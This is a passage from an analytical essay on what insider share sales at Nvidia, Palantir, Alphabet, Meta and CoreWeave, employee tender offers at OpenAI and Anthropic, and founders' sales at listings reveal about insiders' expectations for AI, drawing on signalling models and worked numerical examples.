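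Some share transfers are weaker evidence of an executive's beliefs than they look. In March 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had about 72% of her 4.4 million shares in grantor retained annuity trusts, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). An executive who sets up such a trust puts in shares and takes back, over a few years, their starting value plus interest at a rate the government sets. If the shares grow faster than that, the excess goes to her heirs largely free of gift tax. If they do badly, she gets them all back and has lost little beyond legal fees. An executive who doubted the shares would rise could set up the trust almost as cheaply as one who expected them to, so it fails Spence's condition for an informative signal.

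### How much of their holdings Nvidia's insiders sold

The table compares the main reported sales with what each person owned. The 2024 percentages come from PortfolioSavvy, a site that compiles filings. Most of the later percentages are estimates based on the holdings in Nvidia's annual report.

| Insider | Period | Amount sold | Share of holding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive | 2024 | $713 million | 0.7% |
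| Tench Coxe, director | Year to late 2024 | $525 million | 5.7% |
| Mark Stevens, director | Year to late 2024 | $436 million | 7.9% |
| Harvey Jones, director | Year to late 2024 | $53 million | 5.3% |
| Colette Kress, finance chief | Year to late 2024 | $45 million | 3.1% |
| Jensen Huang | June to October 2025 | Just over $1 billion | 0.7% |
| Ajay Puri, head of field operations | January 2026 | $74 million | About 11% |
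| Mark Stevens | June 2026 | $407 million | 5.5% |
| Mark Stevens | August 31 to September 18, 2026 | $947 million | 13% |
| Timothy Teter, general counsel | November 19, 2026 | $4.5 million | 1% |

Huang's 2025 sales raised the most money, but they and his 2024 sales were the smallest as a proportion of the seller's holding. *Will Nvidia's Next Peak Take Time?* (Malik, 2026) reports a sale by Puri. Assuming he sold at around $180 a share, the proportion of his holding that he sold was about fifteen times Huang's.

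### Huang's preset sales

Huang adopted a plan in March 2025 to sell up to 6 million shares by the end of that year. His broker began selling in late June, after roughly the minimum wait the SEC requires. The shares were worth about $865 million when selling began, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Completes $1 Billion Share Sale* (2025), but the price then rose by more than 40% and the sales brought in over $1 billion. Huang's sales had totaled $713 million in 2024, and the higher price explains the increase, since he sold about the same fraction of his shares in both years.

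The broker made the last sales on October 29, 2025, the day Nvidia's shares reached a peak that they had not passed by the following March. The timing was probably luck, because Huang had settled the plan seven months earlier and the deadline was the end of the year.

Huang then sold no shares in 2026, at least up to November 13, according to *Jensen Huang kan sälja aktier för miljarder* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article that draws on the Financial Times. The research on insider silence found that a skipped sale can be a modest sign of optimism. Huang told an audience in Davos that January that his greatest regret was selling too early, and recalled selling shares after Nvidia's 1999 listing to buy his parents a Mercedes. But a chief executive has much to gain from sounding reluctant to sell, and he had just raised about $1.7 billion from share sales in two years. His sales had also been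 fairly small for most of his career, so 2024 and 2025 may have been the unusual years, rather than 2026.

Nvidia forbids its executives to use their shares as collateral for loans. At companies that allow it, a founder who reports no sales on Form 4 may still have raised a lot of cash by borrowing against shares. Huang could not do this, so his decision to keep his shares is easier to interpret.

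Jensen Huang kept nearly all of his Nvidia shares. In March 2026 he controlled 870.6 million shares, or 3.58% of the company. His charitable foundation held 58.7 million of these, so he had a financial interest in only about 812 million. Bilanz's *Jensen Huang* (2026), a Swiss reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, valued the full holding, including the foundation's shares, at more than $109 billion in early December. On November 20, the fall in Nvidia's share price cost Huang about $16.6 billion on paper, more than five times the roughly $3 billion he had raised from selling shares since 1999.

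By Merton's formula, almost anyone in Huang's position should have sold far more, but there are reasons to hold besides enormous confidence. His stake equals about six days of trading in Nvidia's shares, and he could not sell much of it quickly without pushing the price down. Investors would also take heavy selling by the founder as a warning, which would lower the value of his remaining shares. And he could bear a loss more easily than an engineer with most of her savings in the company, because he would still have about $10 billion if the shares lost 90% of their value. The holding is better evidence that Huang doesn't expect a collapse than that he expects any particular rate of progress in AI.

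Gerut (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang holds $52.5 million less in Nvidia stock* on December 2 that Huang's holding had shrunk since September and that his filings did not explain the change. Gifts, tax payments and sales can all reduce a holding. For eleven days in November, most of the reporting rules did not apply to Huang because he was neither an executive nor a director and owned too little of the company to count as a large shareholder. The unexplained drop is about 0.05% of his shares, too little to alter any conclusion about his beliefs.

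### Stevens's sales

Stevens is a long-serving Nvidia director and a former managing partner of Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invested early in the company. Little of his holding came from his pay as a director, since Nvidia granted him only 1,799 shares in 2025 and he owned about 34 million in March 2026.

Paydirt's *Mark A Stevens sold $300.1M of NVIDIA (NVDA)* lists his filings one by one. These are the sales from December 2025 onward, with average prices worked out from the totals:

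| Date of sale | Shares sold | Proceeds | Average price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 5, 2025 | 350,000 | $63.6 million | $182 |
| December 19, 2025 | 222,500 | $40.1 million | $180 |
| March 20, 2026 | 221,682 | $38.5 million | $174 |
| June 2, 2026 | 1,000,000 | $221.1 million | $221 |
| June 18, 2026 | 885,000 | $186.0 million | $210 |
| From August 31, 2026 | 1,848,501 | $410.8 million | $222 |
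| From September 3, 2026 | 1,022,239 | $235.6 million | $230 |
| September 18, 2026 | 1,366,000 | $300.1 million | $220 |

The last three filings cover about 4.2 million shares, which Stevens sold without a trading plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia board director cashed out $1 billion in stock*. By the standards of research on insider trades, these sales are notable because they were large, he apparently chose their timing, and each was several times the size of his sales the previous winter. He sold about 18% of his shares between late March and mid-September. His holding had fallen by about 12% over the previous eighteen months, judging by the 38.6 million shares listed in PortfolioSavvy's *Mark A. Stevens* (2024), a copy of one of his earlier filings.

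Other details suggest ordinary diversification. Stevens had been selling for years, including in September 2024. Nvidia usually reports results in late February, May, August and November. All the sales in the table came within about four weeks of one of those dates, when companies typically let insiders trade. He also sold much more once the price had risen from about $175 to more than $210, which is consistent with either diversification or a belief that the shares had become too expensive.

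Suppose Nvidia shares made up 80% of Stevens's wealth in August (an invented figure). After he sold 13% of his shares, about 70% of his wealth would still have been in Nvidia. In the earlier example, an executive who expected the shares to beat the safe rate by 30 percentage points a year wanted only 40% of their wealth in them. Stevens could therefore be extremely optimistic about Nvidia and still have good reason to sell.

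Tom's Hardware asked whether Stevens had known something that other investors did not, because Huang resigned two months after the sales. There is no official finding that he did. Selling early saved Stevens about $290 million on the shares he sold, but he kept about 28 million others, which by November 24 were worth roughly $1.9 billion less than at his average selling price that autumn. If he had expected the fall, he would have had a strong reason to sell more.

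His sales are the best evidence in Nvidia's recent record that an insider thought the shares were fully priced, but that evidence is still fairly weak. They are even weaker evidence that he doubted AI progress, because he may have sold only because he thought the shares were overpriced, like the engineer in the earlier example.

### Two weeks in November

Nvidia's shares tumbled on November 12, 2026, when the company announced Huang's resignation, according to ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). News organizations had published allegations about his private life that raised national security questions. On November 17, the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was conducting a civil inquiry involving Nvidia, possibly into its statements to investors. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Names Interim CEO; WSJ Reports SEC Inquiry* (2026) reported that the inquiry's full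 scope was unclear and that the SEC declined to comment.

Two days later Teter, the general counsel, sold 30,000 shares at an average of about $151. The next day the price fell 14%, to $125.53, and *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Sold $4.5 Million of Nvidia Stock* (Ehsan, 2026) could not identify a specific cause. Teter had adopted the plan behind the sale on May 22, which makes the timing less suspicious than it would otherwise look with regulators asking questions. Under the same plan, the broker had already sold a similar number of shares, 30,460, on September 21 at about $223 each, so the November sale brought in about a third less per share.

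The comparison with the next day's price is also selective. On Monday, November 23, Nvidia announced that its board had unanimously reinstated Huang, while a committee of independent directors continued its investigation. The shares rose 31% that day to $165.05. If Teter's broker had sold one trading day later, the sale would have brought in about $770,000 less, but two trading days later it would have brought in about $410,000 more.

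Monday's rise added about $950 billion to Nvidia's market value. Most investors' beliefs about the future of AI presumably hadn't changed since Friday afternoon. They now knew that someone different would run the company, and perhaps they expected it to have a different amount of trouble with the government. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only days earlier the chair had said the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Even a close observer of the company could therefore have been badly wrong about the price that week.

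Price swings of this kind make it much harder to learn about AI from insiders' trades. The usual way to judge whether a sale was informed is to see what the shares did next. By that test, sales in September look very well timed if judged on November 20 and less so on November 23, and neither result has much to do with whether more computing power will keep producing better models. Researchers can average out such accidents over hundreds of thousands of trades, but an observer of one company with a handful of important sellers can't. Comparing that company's shares with those of other chip companies would remove only the news that affected them all.

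### Palantir, Alphabet, Meta and CoreWeave

*AI Trailblazers Nvidia, Palantir, Alphabet, and Meta Are Shaking Wall Street* (2026), an article from the investment site The Motley Fool, added up insider sales at the four companies over the year ending in July 2026. Insiders sold about $1.82 billion of shares at Nvidia, $1.02 billion at the data analysis software company Palantir, $348 million at Meta and $243 million at Alphabet, Google's parent. The article called the combined $3.4 billion a warning, though it acknowledged that some of the sales probably covered tax bills.

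A few people can account for much of such a total. Five of Stevens's filings, from December 2025 to June 2026, add up to about $549 million, or 30% of Nvidia's $1.82 billion. Part of Huang's preset selling in 2025 also fell within the period the total covers. The $1.82 billion is about 1% of the combined holdings of Nvidia's executives and directors.

Insiders at Alphabet and Meta sold an even smaller proportion of their combined holdings. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, each own shares worth more than $100 billion, so the proportion sold was well under half of 1% at either company. These low sales are loosely consistent with both companies' large capital spending, but founders who want to keep voting control would hold their shares whatever they believed about AI.

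Palantir is a small fraction of Nvidia's size, yet its insiders sold more than half as much stock as Nvidia's did. They may have thought the shares were expensive, and The Motley Fool noted that Palantir's share price was well above historical norms relative to its revenue. If so, the sales reflect a view of one software company's share price, and the insiders could still expect rapid progress in AI, because Palantir mostly applies models that others build.

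CoreWeave, which rents out data centers full of Nvidia chips, is harder to compare because it listed its shares only in March 2025. A lock-up, an agreement that bars existing shareholders from selling for a period after a listing, kept most of its insiders from selling until August. People who have waited years for their first chance to sell will usually take it, so CoreWeave's first year of sales is a poor guide to what its executives expect. Unlike Alphabet and Meta, CoreWeave also borrows heavily to build data centers and depends on a few large customers, so an executive might sell because the debt worries her and still expect demand for computing to grow for years.

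### Why insiders rarely buy

The Motley Fool counted no purchases by insiders at Nvidia, Palantir, Alphabet or Meta during its twelve-month period. Ehsan also found no discretionary purchases by Nvidia insiders, and Malik described their trades since early 2024 as almost entirely sales. Insiders normally sell more than they buy. Lakonishok and Lee found that managers across the US market sold nearly five times as much stock as they bought, but a year with no purchases at four large companies is lopsided even by that standard.

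The Motley Fool took the lack of insider buying to mean that insiders don't think their shares are a good deal. The usual reply is that people paid in stock have little reason to buy more, and Nvidia's pay figures support this. In the year to January 2026, a typical outside director received $85,000 in cash and about $279,000 in shares, so more than three quarters of the pay was stock. For Huang, 96% of target pay depended on the company's performance.

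An insider who is paid in stock can also bet on the company by keeping her shares. When $100,000 of shares vest, meaning that they become fully hers, she can sell them and put the money in an index fund. Keeping them is nearly the same investment decision as receiving $100,000 in cash and buying the company's shares. Form 4 reports a purchase, but a decision to keep shares shows up only as the absence of a sale. The fraction of newly vested shares that insiders keep would therefore be a better measure of their optimism than the number of purchases.

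A few of Nvidia's directors have gone slightly further by deferring delivery of shares that had already vested. By March 2026 Coxe had deferred 23,867 shares, a tiny addition to his 30.6 million. Melissa Lora had deferred 12,878, most of what she owned in the company, and Aarti Shah 9,487. A director can't sell shares she hasn't received, so deferral keeps her invested in Nvidia for longer. It also postpones the income tax, which is probably the main attraction, but a director who expected the shares to collapse would be unlikely to accept the delay.

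The reply about stock pay is much stronger for some insiders than for others. Huang and Stevens don't need more Nvidia shares, but Lora and John Dabiri, another director, each had fewer than 15,000, worth about $2.3 million in late November. A director with a modest holding and substantial savings elsewhere could sensibly buy more if she thought the market badly undervalued the shares.

In November, when the shares were more than 40% below their September level, directors who knew that the board was discussing Huang's return had private information that made trading illegal, so their failure to buy at $125 is not evidence that they thought the shares were worth less.

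## Employee tender offers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike Nvidia's executives, OpenAI's staff still can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, and Anthropic's staff couldn't until the company listed its shares in November 2026. Their main chance to sell has been the tender offer, in which a private company lets staff sell shares at a set price to investors or back to the company.

Current and former OpenAI employees have sold more than $16 billion of shares since 2021, mostly in large organised sales. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic employees sold less stock than investors wanted to buy, which is less usual. Within weeks, other investors were offering more than twice the price, so the employees who kept their shares had judged them well. They could have done so without a firm view on how far AI will progress.

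### How a tender offer works

Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*, reported the terms of a sale that OpenAI ran in December 2024:

1. OpenAI arranged for the Japanese investment group SoftBank to pay $210 a share. The price matched the $157 billion valuation from OpenAI's fundraising round that October.
2. Only people who had received their stock more than two years earlier could sell. About 400 current and former employees qualified, at a company with more than 2,000 staff.
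3. Nobody could sell more than $10 million of vested shares.
4. SoftBank would buy $1.6 billion of shares at most.
5. Staff had until December 24 to decide whether to sell, and how much.
6. If they offered too much, current employees came first. Former employees could count on selling only $2 million each.

Employees control only the fifth step. They can't choose the month or hold out for a better price, and the terms change from one sale to the next. OpenAI's earlier sales, for instance, penalized former employees who joined competitors. Topline, a business newsletter, puts the usual limit on how much a person can sell at 20% of their vested shares.

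An employee also can't be sure of another chance to sell. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the investment firm Thrive Capital was close to completing a purchase of employee shares. Clark's *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares* had reported that the deal valued OpenAI at $80 billion or more. Three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they now expected no sale, or one at a lower price. The deal looked safe again once staff were working to bring Altman back. But employees who had seen the sale put at risk had good reason to sell at the next opportunity, whatever they thought of AI.

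Outsiders learn little about who sold. Form 4 doesn't cover these sales, so reporters rely on leaks from people who have seen the terms, which usually include only the valuation and a rough total. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, seemed to qualify for the 2024 sale if they still owned OpenAI shares. Anthropic declined to say whether any of its employees took part, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the three had money in Anthropic's main rival.

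The main sales since late 2024 were these:

| Sale | Valuation | Amount sold | Buyer | Known limits on sellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | SoftBank | Stock at least two years old; $10 million each |
| Anthropic, spring 2025 | $61.5 billion | Several hundred million dollars | Anthropic | Two years' service; 20% of shares, up to $2 million |
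| OpenAI, mid-2025 | $300 billion | $1 billion | SoftBank | – |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Thrive, SoftBank and three others | Two years; $30 million each |
| Anthropic, February to April 2026 | $350 billion | Less than investors wanted | Outside investors | One year's service |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | OpenAI | – |

OpenAI employees had sold nearly $3 billion of shares before the two largest sales, according to Mascarenhas's *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares*. Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* describes an early sale that valued the company at only about $27 billion. Employees in that sale sold rights to future profits because OpenAI did not yet give them ordinary shares.

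### Measuring take-up

Commentators often judge employees' confidence by how much of an offer they use. Take-up is the value of shares sold as a fraction of the value that could have been sold. With a cap in dollars, it is

take-up = total sold / sum, over everyone eligible, of the smaller of (the cap, her eligible shares).

Outsiders seldom know the denominator of that fraction, the amount employees were allowed to sell. Suppose ten employees each own $10 million of vested shares, and the company lets each of them sell 20%. All ten would like to sell everything, so each sells the full $2 million, and take-up is 100%. A reporter who knew only that staff owned $100 million of shares and sold $20 million might wrongly conclude that they kept the other 80% because they believed in the company.

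A shortage of buyers can cause the same mistake. In OpenAI's 2024 sale, $2 billion of stock was eligible, but SoftBank would buy only $1.6 billion. Take-up couldn't have passed 80% even if all 400 people had tried to sell all their eligible stock. That stock averaged $5 million a person, so the $10 million cap could have limited at most half of them.

### OpenAI in October 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI staff planned to sell about $6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, according to *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025). OpenAI then raised the limit to $10.3 billion (Particle, *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*) and gave staff until the end of September to opt in. They sold roughly $6.6 billion, according to *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale* (Reuters, via RTÉ).

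Accounts of this sale sometimes confuse the $500 billion valuation with a $300 billion one. The lower figure came from OpenAI's main funding round that year, and SoftBank had also used it in its separate $1 billion purchase from employees. Staff who sold in that earlier deal got 40% less per share than those who sold that autumn.

OpenAI's share sale totaled $6.6 billion, 64% of the $10.3 billion limit. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's $6.6B secondary share sale closes below the $10.3B authorized* (2025) reports that insiders called the gap a sign of confidence, but also mentions reports that some employees had to sell less than they wanted. If those reports are right, employees offered more shares than buyers had money for. The total was close to the $6 billion originally planned, which fits that explanation. It would also fit if most employees had decided in August how much to sell and ignored the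 higher limit.

The insiders' account deserves little weight on its own, since they own the shares and it cost them nothing to say so.

More than 600 people sold shares, according to press reports, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Together, those 75 sold $2.25 billion, about a third of the $6.6 billion total. The remaining $4.35 billion came from at least 525 people, who averaged about $8 million each.

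For the 75 people who sold the $30 million maximum, the sale shows only the least they were willing to sell. That amount would be nearly everything for a researcher with $35 million of shares, but only 5% for an early employee with $600 million, who might have sold half if OpenAI had allowed it. The other sellers stopped below the cap, so their amounts could reflect a choice. But $8 million could be all that one person was allowed to sell and a tenth of what another owned, and the averages don't distinguish the two cases.

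So the 64% shows that several hundred people with good knowledge of OpenAI were willing to sell millions of dollars of stock at a $500 billion valuation, but it doesn't measure their confidence. Merton's formula predicts such sales by people with most of their wealth in one company. By March 2026 a share was worth roughly 45% more.

### When OpenAI was the buyer

In OpenAI's next sale, in August 2026, employees sold an even larger amount, about $7 billion of shares, at a valuation of $852 billion, the same as in the $122 billion funding round in March. This time OpenAI bought the shares itself. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, attributes this to two people familiar with the deal. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* gives the same account, citing Bloomberg.

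The buyer's identity matters because an outside investor who buys shares at an $852 billion valuation is betting that they are worth that much. When a company buys its own shares, its managers spend money that belongs to all the shareholders, and they may do it mainly to keep staff from leaving. The price was also set in March, so nobody outside OpenAI had to agree in August that the shares were still worth that much. There was some reason to doubt it. The Chinese article reports that a few of OpenAI's large investors had privately worried about how fast it was spending, and that others had invested in Anthropic as a hedge.

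OpenAI used $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026, so its $7 billion stock purchase cost about as much as six months of cash use at that rate. It could afford the purchase after the March funding round. But a company that wanted every available dollar for computing power would have bought back the stock only if it thought losing employees would hurt more than having less computing power.

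The employees had a strong reason to sell that was unrelated to AI. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June, but by August it was leaning towards 2027. Altman reportedly told advisers that he would not accept a valuation below $1 trillion, about 17% more than staff were getting. An employee who agreed that the company was worth $1 trillion could still prefer to sell at a valuation of $852 billion now than wait for a listing on an uncertain date next year, especially if she owed tax on stock that she couldn't otherwise sell. Take-up also can't be calculated from the $7 billion without the cap and the number of people eligible.

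### Anthropic's unfilled offer

Anthropic ran a smaller sale in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, the company bought shares from people with at least two years' service, at the $61.5 billion valuation from its March funding round. Each could sell 20% of their shares, up to $2 million. By September, new investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, including the $13 billion they put in (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Completes New Funding Round at $183 Billion Value*, 2025). Anyone who sold in the spring missed a gain of about 175% on those shares in a few months.

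The next offer came in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the $350 billion valuation came from a funding round under way at the same time. It was "pre-money", so it excluded the cash new investors were about to add. Outside investors would buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares from current and former employees with at least a year's service, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. Staff had sold less than that when the sale closed.

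The shares they had kept soon gained value. By mid-April, investors' offers valued Anthropic at about $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) put the figure above $900 billion. Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion by June 1, when it announced that it had filed a draft prospectus (Anthropic, 2026). It listed in November at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO*.

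Dividing $1.5 trillion by $350 billion suggests that a share rose more than fourfold, but this overstates the gain. Part of the increase in the company's value was cash from new investors, who received new shares in return. To find the gain per share between two funding rounds, one has to divide the value before the later round's cash by the value after the earlier round's cash. Anthropic was worth $380 billion after it raised $30 billion in February, and $900 billion before it raised the $65 billion. A share therefore rose by a factor of 900/380, or about 2.4. The same adjustment for the listing gives these rough figures, which ignore new shares that Anthropic issued as pay:

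| Price used | Value of $1 million of shares kept in the tender offer |
| --- | --- |
| Tender offer, spring 2026 | $1 million |
| Funding round before June 2026 | $2.4 million |
| Listing, November 2026 | About $3.5 million |

These are paper values before tax. An employee who kept $5 million of shares she could have sold was about $12 million better off by November, based on the listing price.

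### Does the shortfall show confidence?

There is a decent case that it does. Take an employee with all her wealth in Anthropic shares and a risk aversion of 3, like the executive in the earlier example. She sees an 80% chance that the shares will double within months and a 20% chance that they will halve, so she expects an average gain of 70%. If she keeps a fraction *f* of her wealth in shares and the rest in cash, she ends up with 1 + *f* times her wealth in the good case and 1 − *f*/2 times in the bad one. With this degree of risk aversion, the value to her of an extra dollar falls with the cube of her wealth. She should keep shares up to the point where

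0.8 × 1/(1 + *f*)³ = 0.2 × 0.5/(1 − *f*/2)³.

The left side is what she gains from one more dollar in shares, and the right side is what she risks. The two sides are equal when *f* is one half, so even this optimist should sell half her shares, or as much as the cap allows if that is less. She would need to put the chance of doubling at about 97% to justify keeping them all.

An employee in her position who sold nothing therefore either was extremely sure the price would rise or had other reasons for keeping her shares. Some of the possible reasons matter more than others.

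The simplest explanation is that Anthropic may have had too few eligible employees to sell the $6 billion of stock that investors wanted to buy. It had a little over 800 employees in the spring of 2025, and anyone who joined much later than that couldn't take part. If about 800 people were eligible, they would have had to sell an average of $7.5 million each to reach $6 billion. That is close to what the typical OpenAI seller below the cap raised, but many Anthropic staff had joined recently and had few vested shares. Staff may also have sold most of what they could. If caps and vesting limited them to $5 billion, for example, a sale of $4.5 billion would be 90% of that limit, even though it was well below what investors wanted.

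The price was also out of date by the time employees had to decide whether to sell. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T*, points out that within days of the closing Anthropic announced annualized revenue of over $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The $350 billion valuation was 39 times the old figure and less than 12 times the new one. Many employees probably knew that sales were growing quickly before the public did, so they could have seen that $350 billion was too low without any theory about the future of AI.

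Smalera argues more generally that tender prices aren't market prices, because the company chooses both the buyers and the sellers. His employer, Augment, has a brokerage arm and so an interest in this view, and he acknowledges that most tender prices are roughly right. But Anthropic's offer supports him. Buyers wanted more shares at a $350 billion valuation than employees would sell. In an open market, they would have raised their bids until enough employees agreed to sell, but the tender price didn't change and the sale fell short.

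The Chinese article, drawing on The Information, suggests that some Anthropic staff thought they would do better to sell after the company listed its shares. Even an employee who doubted that AI would still be a good business in five years could reasonably wait six months for a higher price. The timing of the listings may also explain much of the contrast with OpenAI, where staff sold $7 billion of shares as their company's listing was slipping into 2027. Researchers at both companies work on similar models and see similar results, so it would be odd if one group had become much more pessimistic about the technology.

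Earlier sales explain less than they seem to. In the example above, an employee would be content to sell nothing if she already had as much money outside the company as in it, but few at Anthropic did. Suppose someone owned $10 million of shares in 2025 and sold the maximum of $2 million. Her other $8 million would have grown to about $42 million by the 2026 offer, leaving less than 5% of her wealth in cash. By Merton's formula, she should have been keener to sell than before. The cash may still have made it easier to hold on to her shares, because someone who has paid off her mortgage can wait more comfortably.

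Taxes can make it worthwhile for employees to delay selling even if they expect the share price to fall. US taxpayers generally pay a lower rate on gains from shares they have held for more than a year. Suppose an employee who recently exercised stock options would pay 50% if she sold now and 37% if she sold in a few months, rates close to the top combined ones in California. She would keep 50 cents per dollar now or 63 cents later, so waiting is better for her unless she expects the price to fall by more than a fifth.

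Planned donations could matter more at Anthropic than elsewhere, since its founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth and some of the staff have similar plans. Donors can usually avoid tax on the gain by giving the shares themselves, so they have no reason to sell first. They may also care less about risk, because a charity may be able to buy nearly as many vaccines with its tenth million dollars as with its first, whereas a tenth million adds little to one person's comfort. If her risk aversion were 1 instead of 3, the employee in the example would keep all her shares at the same 80% odds. Two colleagues with identical forecasts could therefore make opposite choices because one of them planned to donate the money.

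Still, employees who kept their shares took a real risk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026) reports that the company named eight firms offering its shares without permission and warned investors that such purchases would not be valid. An employee who turned down the tender offer therefore couldn't easily sell elsewhere later. If the listing had slipped, as OpenAI's did, or if AI stocks had crashed in the summer, she would have been stuck with her shares. Staff who feared that Anthropic was about to do badly would surely have sold more.

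Most likely, many employees thought the company was worth clearly more than $350 billion and expected to be able to sell their shares at a better price fairly soon. This belief about one company's price over a period of months required them to expect that AI would keep selling well until then, but not that it would transform the economy.

### What ordinary employees know

Most of the sellers were engineers and researchers, not the executives whose trades appear in studies of Form 4 filings. Two studies of listed companies suggest that rank-and-file employees do know something useful about their company's shares.

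Huddart and Lang (2003), in *Information distribution within firms*, examined when more than 50,000 employees at seven companies exercised their stock options. An option lets an employee buy shares at a fixed price for several years, and most people who exercise one sell the shares at once. Exercising early means giving up the chance of a larger gain later, so an employee who expects good news should wait. They found that heavy exercising tended to come before weaker stock returns, among junior employees as well as senior ones.

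*Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* (Babenko and Sen, 2016) studied employees' purchases of their own company's stock. Many US companies let staff buy shares with part of their wages, often at a discount of up to 15%. The discount makes buying attractive to almost everyone, but employees still choose how much of their pay to put in. Companies where ordinary employees bought more went on to have higher stock returns than companies where they bought less.

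Both results make it more plausible that Anthropic's staff knew something when they declined to sell. An engineer who sees how many customers are signing up, or how well the next model works, may have a better idea of the coming months than an investor who sees a slide presentation. But the tender offer was an easier test than those in these studies, because a tender price can stay fixed for weeks, while a stock price moves as soon as news comes out. Employees trading on an exchange gain only from what others don't yet know, but in a tender they can do well just by following public news until the deadline.

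The studies also averaged over many decisions made at different times, while Anthropic's staff all faced the same offer in the same few weeks. They saw the same revenue figures and presumably talked to one another. If several hundred people kept their shares for the same reason, their decisions provide little more evidence than one well-informed person's would, because nearly all of them would be wrong if that reason were wrong.

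## Founders' sales, lock-ups and giving pledges at stock-market listings

When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, each of its seven co-founders sold about $280 million of stock and kept about $20 billion. Outsiders can learn little from the sales, which some commentators treated as a warning, because the founders sold only 1.4% of their shares. The shares they kept are also weak evidence, since a lock-up stopped the founders from selling them for months.

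### What an owner shows by keeping shares

Owners know their company far better than the people buying its shares at a listing, and they are keenest to sell when they think the price is too high. Hayne Leland and David Pyle's *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* (1977) explains how an owner with a good company can reassure buyers by keeping a large stake. She bears a risk she could have avoided by selling, and an owner who privately expected less of the company would not think that risk worth taking.

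Suppose two owners are each listing a company. One expects hers to be worth $100 million and the other expects his to be worth $60 million, but buyers can't tell the companies apart. Keeping a fraction *k* of the company exposes either owner to a risk that is as bad as losing $40 million × *k*². If keeping *k* persuades buyers that the whole company is worth $100 million, the outcome is worth, in millions of dollars:

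optimist: 100 − 40*k*²

pessimist: 100(1 − *k*) + 60*k* − 40*k*²

The pessimist gets the high price for the shares he sells, but he expects the ones he keeps to be worth less. He could instead sell the whole company for $60 million.

| Fraction kept | Price buyers pay for the whole company | Worth to the optimist | Worth to the pessimist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
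| 30% | $100 million | $96.4 million | $84.4 million |
| 65% | $100 million | $83.1 million | $57.1 million |

If buyers accepted a 30% stake, the pessimist would keep 30% too, and the buyers would learn nothing. If they insist on more than about 62%, the pessimist would rather take his $60 million, but the optimist still gains from keeping that much. Buyers can then infer from her stake what she expects.

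Leland and Pyle allowed for companies of every quality in between. In a simplified version of their model, buyers who see an owner keep a fraction *k* should value the company at

lowest possible value + 2*R* × [−ln(1 − *k*) − *k*],

where *R* is the cost of the risk from keeping the whole company, $40 million in the example. The optimist now has to keep about 70%, because she must also distinguish herself from owners of companies worth $80 million or $95 million.

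The signal depends on the owner disliking risk. If *R* were $10 million, the optimist in the two-owner example would have to keep 83% instead of 62%. If neither she nor the pessimist minded risk at all, no stake smaller than the whole company would distinguish them.

John Downes and Robert Heinkel (1982), in *Signaling and the Valuation of Unseasoned New Issues*, found that companies whose owners kept a larger fraction at listing tended to have higher values. Jay Ritter (1984) pointed out that this could happen without signalling. A company that needs to raise a fixed sum sells a smaller fraction of itself when its shares are expensive, so a high value can lead owners to keep a larger stake.

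### What lock-ups do

A founder's remaining stake is evidence of her beliefs only if she could have sold it. After most listings she can't sell at first, because the banks that run the share sale require existing shareholders to sign a lock-up, usually for 180 days.

Agreeing to a lock-up could signal confidence, since a founder who expected bad news within six months would be reluctant to sign one. It could also simply be a commitment to reassure buyers. Insiders who could sell at once might hide a problem until they had sold, and a lock-up makes them wait while the company publishes a few sets of results. In that case, a founder who isn't optimistic might still sign because she accepts that buyers won't trust her otherwise.

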